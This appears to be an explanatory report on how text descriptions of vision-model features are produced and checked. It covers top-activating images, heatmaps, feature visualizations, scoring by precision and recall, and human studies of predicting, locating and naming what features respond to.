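# Text descriptions of visual features in neural networks, and how to check them

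## What do these images show, and what does a description of them claim?

A feature description is a word, phrase or sentence that states what some part of a neural network responds to, such as "curved edges" or "dog fur". Such descriptions are used in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. When the network processes images, the explainer (the person or model that writes the description) usually works from photographs to which the part responded strongly, overlays that mark regions of those photographs, or synthetic images that an algorithm built to excite the part. Later work tends to use the description without the images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) gave the AI model GPT-5.5 the 25 images that most strongly activated each of their features and asked it for the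 common theme. They then used its labels to explain why their software flagged certain photographs as unlike a classifier's training data, so a wrong label would make the explanation wrong too.

### Layers, features and activations

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each category, such as "husky" or "spoon". It computes the scores through a series of layers, each made up of many small units, or neurons, that output one number each. To get that number, a neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the final scores are right on labelled examples, and nobody decides in advance what a given neuron should respond to. Convolutional networks repeat each neuron's computation at every position in the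 image, and the resulting grid of numbers is called a channel. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch. Every layer updates these lists, partly by mixing in information from other patches.

A feature is any part of a network that produces a single number for an input, and its activation is that number for a given image or patch. A feature can be a neuron, a channel (if we average its grid of values), or a direction, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a similarly broad definition, which includes anything that turns an input into one number.

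Many features look easy to name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes early neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier, that respond to curves and later ones that respond to dog heads. But the same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images for this neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no shared element. A feature that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and a phrase that names one of them leaves out the rest. Olah and colleagues suspect that networks spread single concepts over many neurons, an arrangement called superposition, which would let a layer represent more concepts than it has neurons.

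A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to untangle these mixtures. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply it to vision transformers. Their SAE takes the list of numbers x that the transformer holds for one patch, computes a much longer list f, and rebuilds x from it:

f = max(0, A(x − b) + c)

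x̂ = Df + b

Here A and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training sets all four by minimizing ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of f). The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. As a result, most entries of f are zero for any one patch. Each entry is the activation of one SAE feature, out of 24,576 in their case. Karmacharya and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

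Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one concept. The 2025 paper *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* offers some support. CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions. The images that most strongly activate its original features look like mixtures, while those for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features share blond hair, a land or water background, or printed text. But this evidence has the same weaknesses as other evidence from top-activating images.

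### Top-activating images

To find a feature's top-activating images, a researcher runs the network on a probing set, often tens of thousands of photographs, and keeps the few with the highest activations. In a vision transformer, the feature has a separate activation for every patch, so the researcher also needs a rule for ranking whole images. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) ranks them by the mean activation over all patches. However, early-layer features are often active on only one or a few patches, in which case the whole photograph is of very little use to an explainer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore shows the most active patches instead of whole images.

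The selection leaves out images with lower activations, and Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect those images account for. In ResNet-50, another convolutional classifier, they set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image of a standard test collection. On average, the 15 images with the highest activations accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top tenth of the collection for 31%. Per image, the top 15 accounted for more than eight times the average effect, but they are so few that nearly all of the neuron's effect was on other images.

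Images that activate a neuron less strongly can also show a different subject. Neuron 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50 activates most strongly on snow and skiing scenes, and less strongly on dogs and similar animals. An explainer shown only the top images would write "snow" and miss the dogs. An appendix to *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces an automatic labelling method, reports a similar check on selected neurons that are easy to interpret. The labels fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different things. Colour labels still fitted better than object labels, perhaps because the probing set had few images of any given object.

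Some features respond to similar things at strong and weak activations. For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated a particular InceptionV1 neuron. The images were drawn from every level of activation. Strong activations came from clean curves, weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted, and strongly negative values (before the network replaces them with zero) from curves that faced another way. Clean and imperfect curves together made up about 55% of the neuron's expected output, and *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise. The top images were a fair guide to this neuron, but establishing that required images from the full range of activations.

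Some researchers collect every image that activates a feature above a cutoff, so the choice of cutoff affects which images the explainer sees. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a mathematical analysis and a small simulation, that the images in such a collection tend to cluster just above the cutoff. A slight shift in the cutoff can then change many of the images and suggest a different meaning.

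### Heatmaps

If a feature's top-activating photograph shows a dog in a kitchen, the feature could be responding to the dog, the floor or the fridge. A heatmap narrows this down by colouring the regions associated with the activation. The simplest version, common for SAE features, colours each patch by how strongly the feature activates there.

In a transformer, the coloured patch may not contain what activated the feature, because each layer moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, give the example of a CLIP feature they call "Despair". Its highest activation in one picture falls on a patch of background floor, so someone relying on the heatmap might have described the feature as "floor". They traced that activation back through the network to spilled pills in the input, and the feature turned out to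 be active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together.

To test the tracing method, they started from a blank image and restored patches one by one. The activation recovered faster when they restored patches in order of traced importance than in order of activation. They also checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features with a displaced activation were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% at layer 22. This count is rough because it depends on their judgement and covers one model. Even at layer 22, though, the heatmaps of a large majority of features pointed to roughly the right place.

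### Feature visualizations

A feature visualization is a synthetic image. An algorithm starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the feature's activation, adjusts the image slightly to raise the activation, and repeats this many times. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so Olah and colleagues treat these images as evidence of what causes the feature to activate. A photograph can't provide that evidence because it also contains things that may not affect the activation. For example, many of the photographs that activate the curve neuron most strongly show clocks, which have hands and numerals as well as a curved rim.

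Without constraints, the procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the feature but looks nothing like a photograph. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the usual remedies, which are to penalize fine-grained patterns, shift or rotate the image slightly between steps, or search only among images that a model of real photographs can produce. With a strong constraint of the last kind, the images look realistic, but it becomes hard to tell which parts come from the feature and which from the constraint. Zhou and colleagues see a trade-off between photographs, which may not include anything that activates the feature strongly, and optimized images, which activate it strongly but look unnatural.

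A visualization also shows only one of the inputs that strongly activate a neuron. *Feature Visualization* includes an image generated for an InceptionV1 neuron that has two eyes and downward-curving edges, and looks like the top of a dog's head. When the algorithm generated several images together, with a penalty for similarity, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward. This made fur texture a better guess, and photographs broadly supported it. One photograph showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

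The image that activates a feature most strongly can even look unlike everything that normally activates it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) repeats an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which the "optimal" image for a neuron that responds to random static may be a plain grey square.

### The description as a hypothesis

Suppose an explainer looks at such images and writes "dog". The word covers every image of a dog, including those never run through the network. Oikarinen and colleagues define an explanation mathematically, as a human-readable approximation of the function that maps each input to the feature's activation. A reader should be able to use it to predict which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. The explanation is therefore a hypothesis, and it can be false even when it fits every image the explainer saw. A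 description is plausible if it seems to fit those images, but it is accurate only if it predicts activations on images the explainer did not see.

Stevens and colleagues found that a plausible description of a feature did not fit the images that activated it most. They had first found a CLIP feature that was active on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then searched for a counterpart in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, and found a feature that was active on their Brazilian pictures. However, the top-activating images for that feature in a general collection showed lamps.

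Leavitt and Morcos explain why people accept such descriptions too easily. A striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully, and a researcher who inspects pictures informally can read a favourite theory into them, as in a Rorschach test. Their clearest evidence concerns saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that many methods still drew nearly the same map. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right while conveying little about the network.

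Leavitt and Morcos propose treating intuition as a starting point and turning it into a claim that an experiment could refute, with a stated alternative. They grade such claims by strength. "Selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test, while "selective neurons exist" is testable but establishes little. A strong claim would be that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective those neurons are, with the stated alternative that the network relies on combinations of neurons.

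Even a description as short as "curves" makes several claims, which need to be separated before anyone can test it. *Curve Detectors* does this. One claim is that curves themselves cause the feature to activate, rather than something that often accompanies them. Another is that curves of many sizes, colours and textures activate it. A third is that nothing else activates it meaningfully. A feature can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. For example, the neuron for cats and cars responds to real cat faces, but "cat faces" is not a full description of it because it also responds to cars.

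### What triggers a feature and what the feature does

A description of a neuron can make a claim about its inputs, such as "curves activate this neuron," or about its outputs, such as "this neuron helps the network recognize wheels." Either claim can be true without the other. Oikarinen and colleagues call these explanations input-based and output-based, and suggest that an ideal account might need a separate description for each. The images discussed so far are evidence about inputs. To support a claim about outputs, Olah and colleagues had to look further along the network, where they found that detectors for circles and spirals use the curve neurons.

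Leavitt and Morcos cite a neuron in a text model whose activation tracked whether a passage was positive or negative in tone. When Donnelly and Roegiest disabled it in 2019, the model's ability to detect tone barely changed. A description can therefore be accurate about what activates a feature and still mislead readers about the feature's importance. Testing importance requires an intervention, such as steering (adding the feature's direction to the network's internal state).

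### Counting hits and misses

Suppose an invented feature is active on 100 of the 10,000 photographs in a probing set, all of dogs in snow. Activations vary continuously, so "active" requires a cutoff. A common rule counts a fixed share of the highest values, here 1%. One explainer gives the description "dog", and another gives "husky in snow". A judge, which can be a person, a model or a set of labels, determines which images each description fits. By its judgments, "dog" fits 500 photographs, including all 100 active ones, and "husky in snow" fits 40, all active. Four measures compare these counts.

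- Recall is the share of active images that the description fits. For "dog" it is 100/100 = 1, and for "husky in snow" 40/100 = 0.4.
- Precision is the share of fitting images on which the feature is active. For "dog" it is 100/500 = 0.2, and for "husky in snow" 40/40 = 1.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. "Dog" gets 0.33 and "husky in snow" 0.57.
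- Intersection over union divides the images that are both active and fitting by those that are at least one of the two. "Dog" gets 100/500 = 0.2 and "husky in snow" 40/100 = 0.4.

F1 equals 2U/(1 + U), where U is intersection over union, so the two rank descriptions in the same order. The definitions above treat the description as a prediction of the feature. Some papers instead treat the feature as a detector for the description, which swaps the names of recall and precision, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out.

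"Dog" is too broad because it leaves out the snow, and 400 dogs in other settings do not activate the feature. Anyone who looks only at the active images will miss this, because "dog" fits all of them. Oikarinen and colleagues observe that the common practice of asking people whether a description matches the top images measures only recall, one of several scores that fail their tests. "Husky in snow" is too narrow because 60 active images show other breeds. A description that names only one trigger of a polysemantic feature is also too narrow. "Dog in snow" would score 1 on all four measures, as long as no inactive photograph in the set shows a dog in snow.

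A description can also name something that often appears with the true trigger, as "clock" would for the curve neuron. Suppose 60 of the 100 active photographs include a sled and no other photograph in the set does. "Sled" then has a recall of 0.6, a precision of 1, an F1 of 0.75 and an intersection over union of 0.6. It beats both "dog" and "husky in snow", although a sled without a dog would leave the feature inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues class this error as a form of excessive breadth. It would appear that way in a probing set with enough variety, where "sled" would also fit inactive images and its precision would fall. These 10,000 photographs cannot reveal the error because they lack a hard negative, an image that resembles the activating ones but does not activate the feature, such as an empty sled in the snow.

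## Can people tell from the images what a feature responds to?

A person who has learned from images what activates a feature should be able to predict its response to new images. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by showing people example images for a feature and asking which of two new photographs activates it more. People usually chose correctly. In a 2026 control experiment, however, people did better than chance even when the examples of what activates the feature carried almost no information.

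### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels of InceptionV1. On each trial, participants saw nine images that activated a channel very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The examples were either photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, or feature visualizations. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with visualizations. With no examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

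A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for visualizations when participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating examples, and 73% and 64% when they saw only one strongly activating example. These figures are close to a best case, because the new photographs came from the two extremes of the channel's activations. Even so, the researchers wrote that they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

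In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same task on 767 features from nine models. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better on features from larger models, or from models trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Visualizations helped less than photographs for every model where the researchers tried both.

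They then ran a harder version of the task on two of the models. The examples stayed at the extremes, but the new photographs came from less extreme points, starting with the 99th percentile of activations. A photograph at that level still activates the feature more than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and came close to guessing when they were visualizations. Much of what people had learned from the most extreme cases did not carry over to slightly weaker ones. This matters for descriptions because, as Oikarinen and Weng found in ResNet-50, most of a neuron's effect is on images other than the few that activate it most.

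*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether visualizations are a better guide than photographs to the cause of an activation. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and tried to pick the copy that activated the feature more. They were right 67% of the time when shown visualizations and 66% to 67% when shown other kinds of examples, so visualizations had no real advantage. With no examples, they were still right 60% of the time. People can probably guess that covering the main object matters more than covering a patch of sky, whatever the feature is.

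### When a feature visualization is misleading

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a visualization can be unrelated to how a feature responds to photographs. They built a feature that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a doughnut. They added a circuit with a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that a visualization algorithm produces. The circuit passes on only the signal from an existing feather feature when the image is a photograph, and only the signal from a doughnut feature when it is synthetic. The algorithm never produces anything like a photograph, so it always optimizes its image to activate the doughnut feature.

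Rewiring the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way only reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method gave all 512 features in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization and left the network's accuracy unchanged. Both methods require tampering with the network, so they matter most to an outside auditor inspecting a model that somebody else built.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They generated a visualization for the output of a category such as "cat", then compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of cats. They scaled the similarity so that photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. The visualizations' scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The visualizations therefore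 activated the "cat" output largely through different features than photographs of cats do. Some difference in early layers is expected because the visualizations look so unlike photographs, but the difference extended into layers that respond to parts of objects. The comparison covers one network and only the features in its last layer, for which the correct category is known.

Their mathematical argument is more general. Suppose we know a feature's highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and the inputs that produce them. If we predict the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every image, our error will never exceed (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method using only this information can guarantee a smaller maximum error, because for any network there is another with the same extremes at the same inputs that behaves very differently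 elsewhere. This is a worst-case result, so visualizations can still be informative about the networks people actually train, and the 82% accuracy in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues suggests they often are. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore what a feature might respond to, but not to confirm it.

### Right answers by elimination

Participants choosing between two photographs can sometimes pick the right one by elimination, without knowing what the feature responds to. If the weakly activating examples all show corn, and one of the new photographs does too, a participant can reject that photograph and choose the other. A few of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they had done this.

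Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the weakly activating examples help people do the task. They reran it for two of the nine models from 2023, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about what activates the feature, so people who relied only on understanding the feature should have scored 50%. The 62 participants tested on ResNet-50 scored 60.0% (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%), and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32 scored 53.6% (51.3% to 55.9%). The weakly activating examples probably explain the scores above 50%, because people shown no examples scored close to 50% in the 2020 experiment.

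Elimination also makes it hard to compare models. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, so ResNet-50 seemed easier to understand. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's control score, ViT-B/32 came out ahead, with about 26 percentage points to ResNet-50's 23.

But the reversal depends on subtracting the control score. Suppose people recognize the feature on a share k of the trials and use elimination or guess on the rest. Their expected score is k + (1 − k)b, where b is the control score. Solving for k gives (0.83 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and (0.80 − 0.536)/(1 − 0.536) = 0.569 for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The control is good evidence that the raw scores are not comparable, but it does not establish which model's features are easier to understand.

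Researchers still use the task, sometimes with an AI model in place of the human participant. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, gave it to GPT-5.6-Terra, using features from sparse autoencoders. They paired photographs that the vision model represents similarly overall but that differ strongly on the feature in question, which makes it harder to eliminate one by its general subject. They tried eight combinations of image collection and vision model:

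- With only a text description, which GPT-5.6-Terra had itself written from the top-activating images, accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 74.1%.
- With the top-activating images themselves, it was higher in every combination, by 0.6 to 5.9 points.
- Adding weakly activating images raised it by a further 1.7 to 6.9 points.

The model probably lost some information when it turned the images into words, but a model that can see the images can also match them by general resemblance. The benefit of weakly activating images is also ambiguous, because they both help an explainer work out which property matters and make elimination possible.

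### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two tasks that participants can't answer by eliminating a wrong option. In both, participants see a feature visualization, nine top-activating photographs and a heatmap for each photograph. In one task, they click where they think the feature is active in a new photograph. The researchers call the result localizability. In the other task, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

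The study covered six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP, and SigLIP, are foundation models, trained on very large datasets for reuse in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer of each model, partly because single neurons are often polysemantic. The same group had argued against using single neurons in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026).

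To find comparable features across models, the researchers used the same 559 photographs for every model and selected the three features that contributed most to its classification of each photograph. This gave 1,677 clicking trials per model, covering 545 to 1,305 different features depending on the model. They also used about 300 features per model in the naming task. They recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks.

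A click gets a score from the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score s is then:

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose 70% of the pixels lie below the mean, so m = 0.7. A click on a spot hotter than 94% of the pixels scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9, and a click on a spot hotter than only 35% scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.7 = 0.25. A click on a spot of exactly average value scores 0.5, whether the heatmap has one small bright area or a broad glow.

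Random clicking does not average 0.5 on every heatmap, although Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level. If every pixel is equally likely to be clicked, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.40 in this example. It is even lower for heatmaps with a small bright area, because most of their pixels lie below the mean. This slightly disadvantages models with concentrated activations, but they still tended to score highest, so the flaw does not explain their lead.

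The table gives the results, with localizability multiplied by 100. Plausibility and agreement are scores for the written descriptions. The first three columns of numbers are medians, and confidence is an average.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labelled images) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
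| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B is the fair comparison for the four foundation models because it is about the same size, and it scored higher than all of them on localizability, plausibility and agreement. This does not seem to depend on which features the sparse autoencoders happened to find. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model, it recovered only about half of the original features for CLIP and DINOv3, and 84% for DINOv2. But counting only the recovered features changed no model's localizability by more than 3.3 points.

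Colin and colleagues also looked for model properties that correlate with these scores. The best predictor was how concentrated a model's heatmaps are, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability. They found no significant correlation with accuracy on ImageNet or with two other tests of ability, and concluded that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a real trade-off could easily go undetected in such a small sample. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy and with segmentation, the task of outlining objects, were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77.

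### The heatmap as the correct answer

The clicking task treats the heatmap as the truth about where a feature is active, but the heatmap is an estimate. The researchers made theirs with RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times and gives more weight to the regions that were visible when the activation was high. RISE avoids the problem of displaced activations, but it can't separate properties that occupy the same place. Gu and colleagues give the example of colour and texture in the same pattern, where a person could click the right spot with the wrong property in mind.

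To check whether the results depended on RISE, Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from a different method, HSIC, which also works by altering the image. Every model's score fell:

| Model | Localizability with RISE | Localizability with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
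| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

The researchers say that the broad ordering survives. ViT-B stays first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops from second place to fourth. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.71, which is not statistically significant with six models (p = 0.11). DINOv2 and SigLIP score lowest in both columns, so the evidence that people find their features harder to locate is fairly solid. The evidence that this is also true of CLIP and DINOv3 is weaker. Participants had also studied RISE heatmaps before they clicked, so they may have learned patterns typical of that method as well as something about the feature.

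Even with a perfect heatmap, a good click would be weak evidence that someone could describe the feature correctly. The feature contributes to the classification of every new photograph, so participants never have to decide whether it is absent. Someone who thinks that a feature for dogs in snow responds to any dog will click on the dog and score well. Participants may also click on the main object by default, and they will score well without understanding the feature if the model's features often coincide with main objects. Zimmermann and colleagues could measure such guesswork in their 2021 study with covered photographs because some participants saw no examples. A similar group in the clicking task would give a better baseline than the mean of the heatmap.

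### Plausibility, agreement and confidence

Colin and colleagues measured the plausibility of each written description with CLIP, which scores how similar a text is to an image. They cropped a small square around the hottest point in each of the nine photographs the participant had seen, then averaged the description's similarity to the nine squares. Descriptions paired with images of an unrelated feature score about 0.19, while the medians for the six models studied range from 0.253 to 0.274. People's descriptions therefore fitted the images much better than random ones would, and the models differed little by comparison. When the researchers repeated the scoring with six other text-image models in place of CLIP, ViT-B always scored above the four foundation models and SigLIP always scored lowest.

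The name fits, but the score does not measure accuracy, because it uses no new photographs and no activations beyond those used to pick and crop the nine images. "Dog" could score well for the feature that responds to dogs in snow, and so could "sled" if sleds appeared in the cropped images.

Colin and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP has its own biases and can't provide ground truth. They say a direct test isn't currently possible because there is no reliable way to match a sentence to a feature in the vision models. But a judge could test a description indirectly by deciding which unseen photographs fit it, and those decisions would be enough to calculate the description's precision and recall. The judge would make mistakes, but the test would at least check the description against new images.

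Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. It was highest for ViT-B, at 0.519, and lowest for DINOv2, at 0.433. Low agreement suggests that the images fit several descriptions. High agreement is harder to interpret, because people who see the same nine photographs can all make the same mistake.

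Confidence was a poor guide to the other scores. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, although it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Its lead was slight, since the six models' averages span only 0.3 of a point, but participants felt at least as sure of its features as of ViT-B's, which they located far more successfully and described in more similar terms.

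## How far do people agree when they name a feature?

Three people who look separately at the top-activating photographs of the feature for dogs in snow might write "dog", "snow" and "dog in snow". All three phrases fit every photograph. Researchers have collected independent descriptions like these since at least 2014, and the answers often differ this much. Some differences are only in word choice, but others mean that the images fit several hypotheses about the feature.

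### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the share of pairs of annotators who give exactly the same answer. It works when annotators choose from a short list, but in free text it treats "dog" and "a dog" as a disagreement. It also gives credit for luck, since two people who pick at random from three labels will agree a third of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

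Here p is the observed share of agreements, and c is the share we would expect if the annotators chose independently but used each label as often as they did. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators each gave one of three labels ("equivalent", "shift" or "break") to 40 sparse autoencoder features. They agreed on 70.0% of the features, but kappa was only 0.576, which implies they would have agreed on about 29% by chance.

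Kappa needs a fixed set of labels. For free text, researchers usually convert each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Identical descriptions score 1. This measure, called cosine similarity, treats "dog" and "puppy" as similar, but it also treats "dog" and "cat" as somewhat similar, even though they predict different images.

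A raw similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline, the average similarity between descriptions of different features. Suppose pairs of descriptions of the same feature have an average similarity of 0.45. If the baseline is 0.40, the correction used in kappa gives (0.45 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.08, and the annotators agree on almost nothing specific to the feature. If the baseline is 0.10, the corrected similarity is 0.39.

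Even identical labels need to be compared with a baseline, because different features can get the same label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found that people had labelled 722 language model features with only 235 different labels, using "plural nouns" for 101 features. From these counts, two features drawn at random would share a label about 3% of the time. But two people looking at different "plural nouns" features could agree perfectly, so features that respond to similar things provide the most demanding baseline.

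### Short labels from crowd workers

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues collected an early set of labels for *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label the neurons of two convolutional networks, one that classified objects and one that classified scenes. Each worker saw the 60 images that most strongly activated a neuron, cut down to the regions responsible. The worker named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple colours up to whole scenes. The researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative activations, which workers had to reject before they could submit.

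The researchers called the share of images that fitted the label its "precision", and about 60% of the neurons in each layer scored above 75%. In this report's terms, this is recall, because it is measured over images that activate the neuron. The same person wrote the label and decided which images fitted it, so the score measures how uniform the images seemed to one person. It is little evidence of whether anyone else would have chosen the same label.

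*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reused these descriptions to check a program that picks labels from a fixed list. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), explains how the researchers settled on one description per neuron. Three people independently described each neuron and rated their confidence. The researchers kept the most common description if the three agreed, and otherwise the one given with the highest confidence. Raters then judged whether that description was valid, and the researchers set aside neurons whose descriptions were not. A second group looked at 15 images for each remaining neuron and voted on whether the description fitted most of them. The researchers called the share of positive votes "human consistency".

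| Layer of the scene network | Neurons with a validated description | Human consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% |

Bau and colleagues took the high figure for layer 5 as a sign that people agree more readily about objects and parts than about shapes and textures. The breakdown in the longer account only partly supports this. Texture descriptions scored 68% in layer 1 but 96% in layer 5, higher than the 90% for object descriptions there. The layer may matter as much as the type of concept, although several of these percentages are based on few neurons.

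Human consistency is also a much easier standard to meet than independent agreement, because the second group only had to accept or reject a phrase, and people accept many phrases they would not have written themselves. All three labels for the feature that responds to dogs in snow would probably pass. The vote also left out every neuron whose description had already failed. Counting those neurons as failures lowers the figure to 37% for layer 2 and 69% for layer 5.

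### Groups of bird images and their names

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier's responses to 12 species of bird. For each species, they trained a small extra network that compressed 4,096 neurons into five features and left the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged. They then showed five annotators heatmaps for the features that contributed most to each classification, with the heatmaps of different features mixed together. The annotators sorted the heatmaps into groups of their own choosing, named the groups, and left out any heatmap they could not interpret.

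The annotators largely agreed about which heatmaps they could name. Most often all five named a heatmap, and next most often none did. To compare how the annotators grouped the heatmaps, the researchers paired each group from one annotator with at most one group from another, choosing the pairs that had the most heatmaps in common. On average, 78% of the heatmaps that both annotators had named fell into paired groups. This rose to 91% when one group could be matched with several smaller ones. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because the method searches for the best match and there were few groups per species.

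People agreed less on the names than on the groups. For the one-to-one pairs, the two names were equivalent in 57% of cases, weighted by the number of shared heatmaps, even though the researchers counted "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. The average ranged from 98% for the red-winged blackbird to 30% for the green-tailed towhee. When the researchers also accepted pairs in which one name covered part of the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye", the overall figure rose to 98%. This standard is lenient, but the result suggests that most disagreements were about how much to include.

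Individual annotators also gave several names to the same feature. For a typical feature, an annotator's largest group contained only about half of the heatmaps they had named. Collecting one name per feature from each person would miss this variation.

### Longer descriptions

In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), Singla, Nushi and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Microsoft tested whether agreement depends on how much people write. They prepared 1,200 displays of features from a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to its input. Each display contained the images that most activated the feature, heatmaps, and copies of the images that an algorithm had altered to increase the activation. Five workers described almost every display, once in at most three words and once in at most 15.

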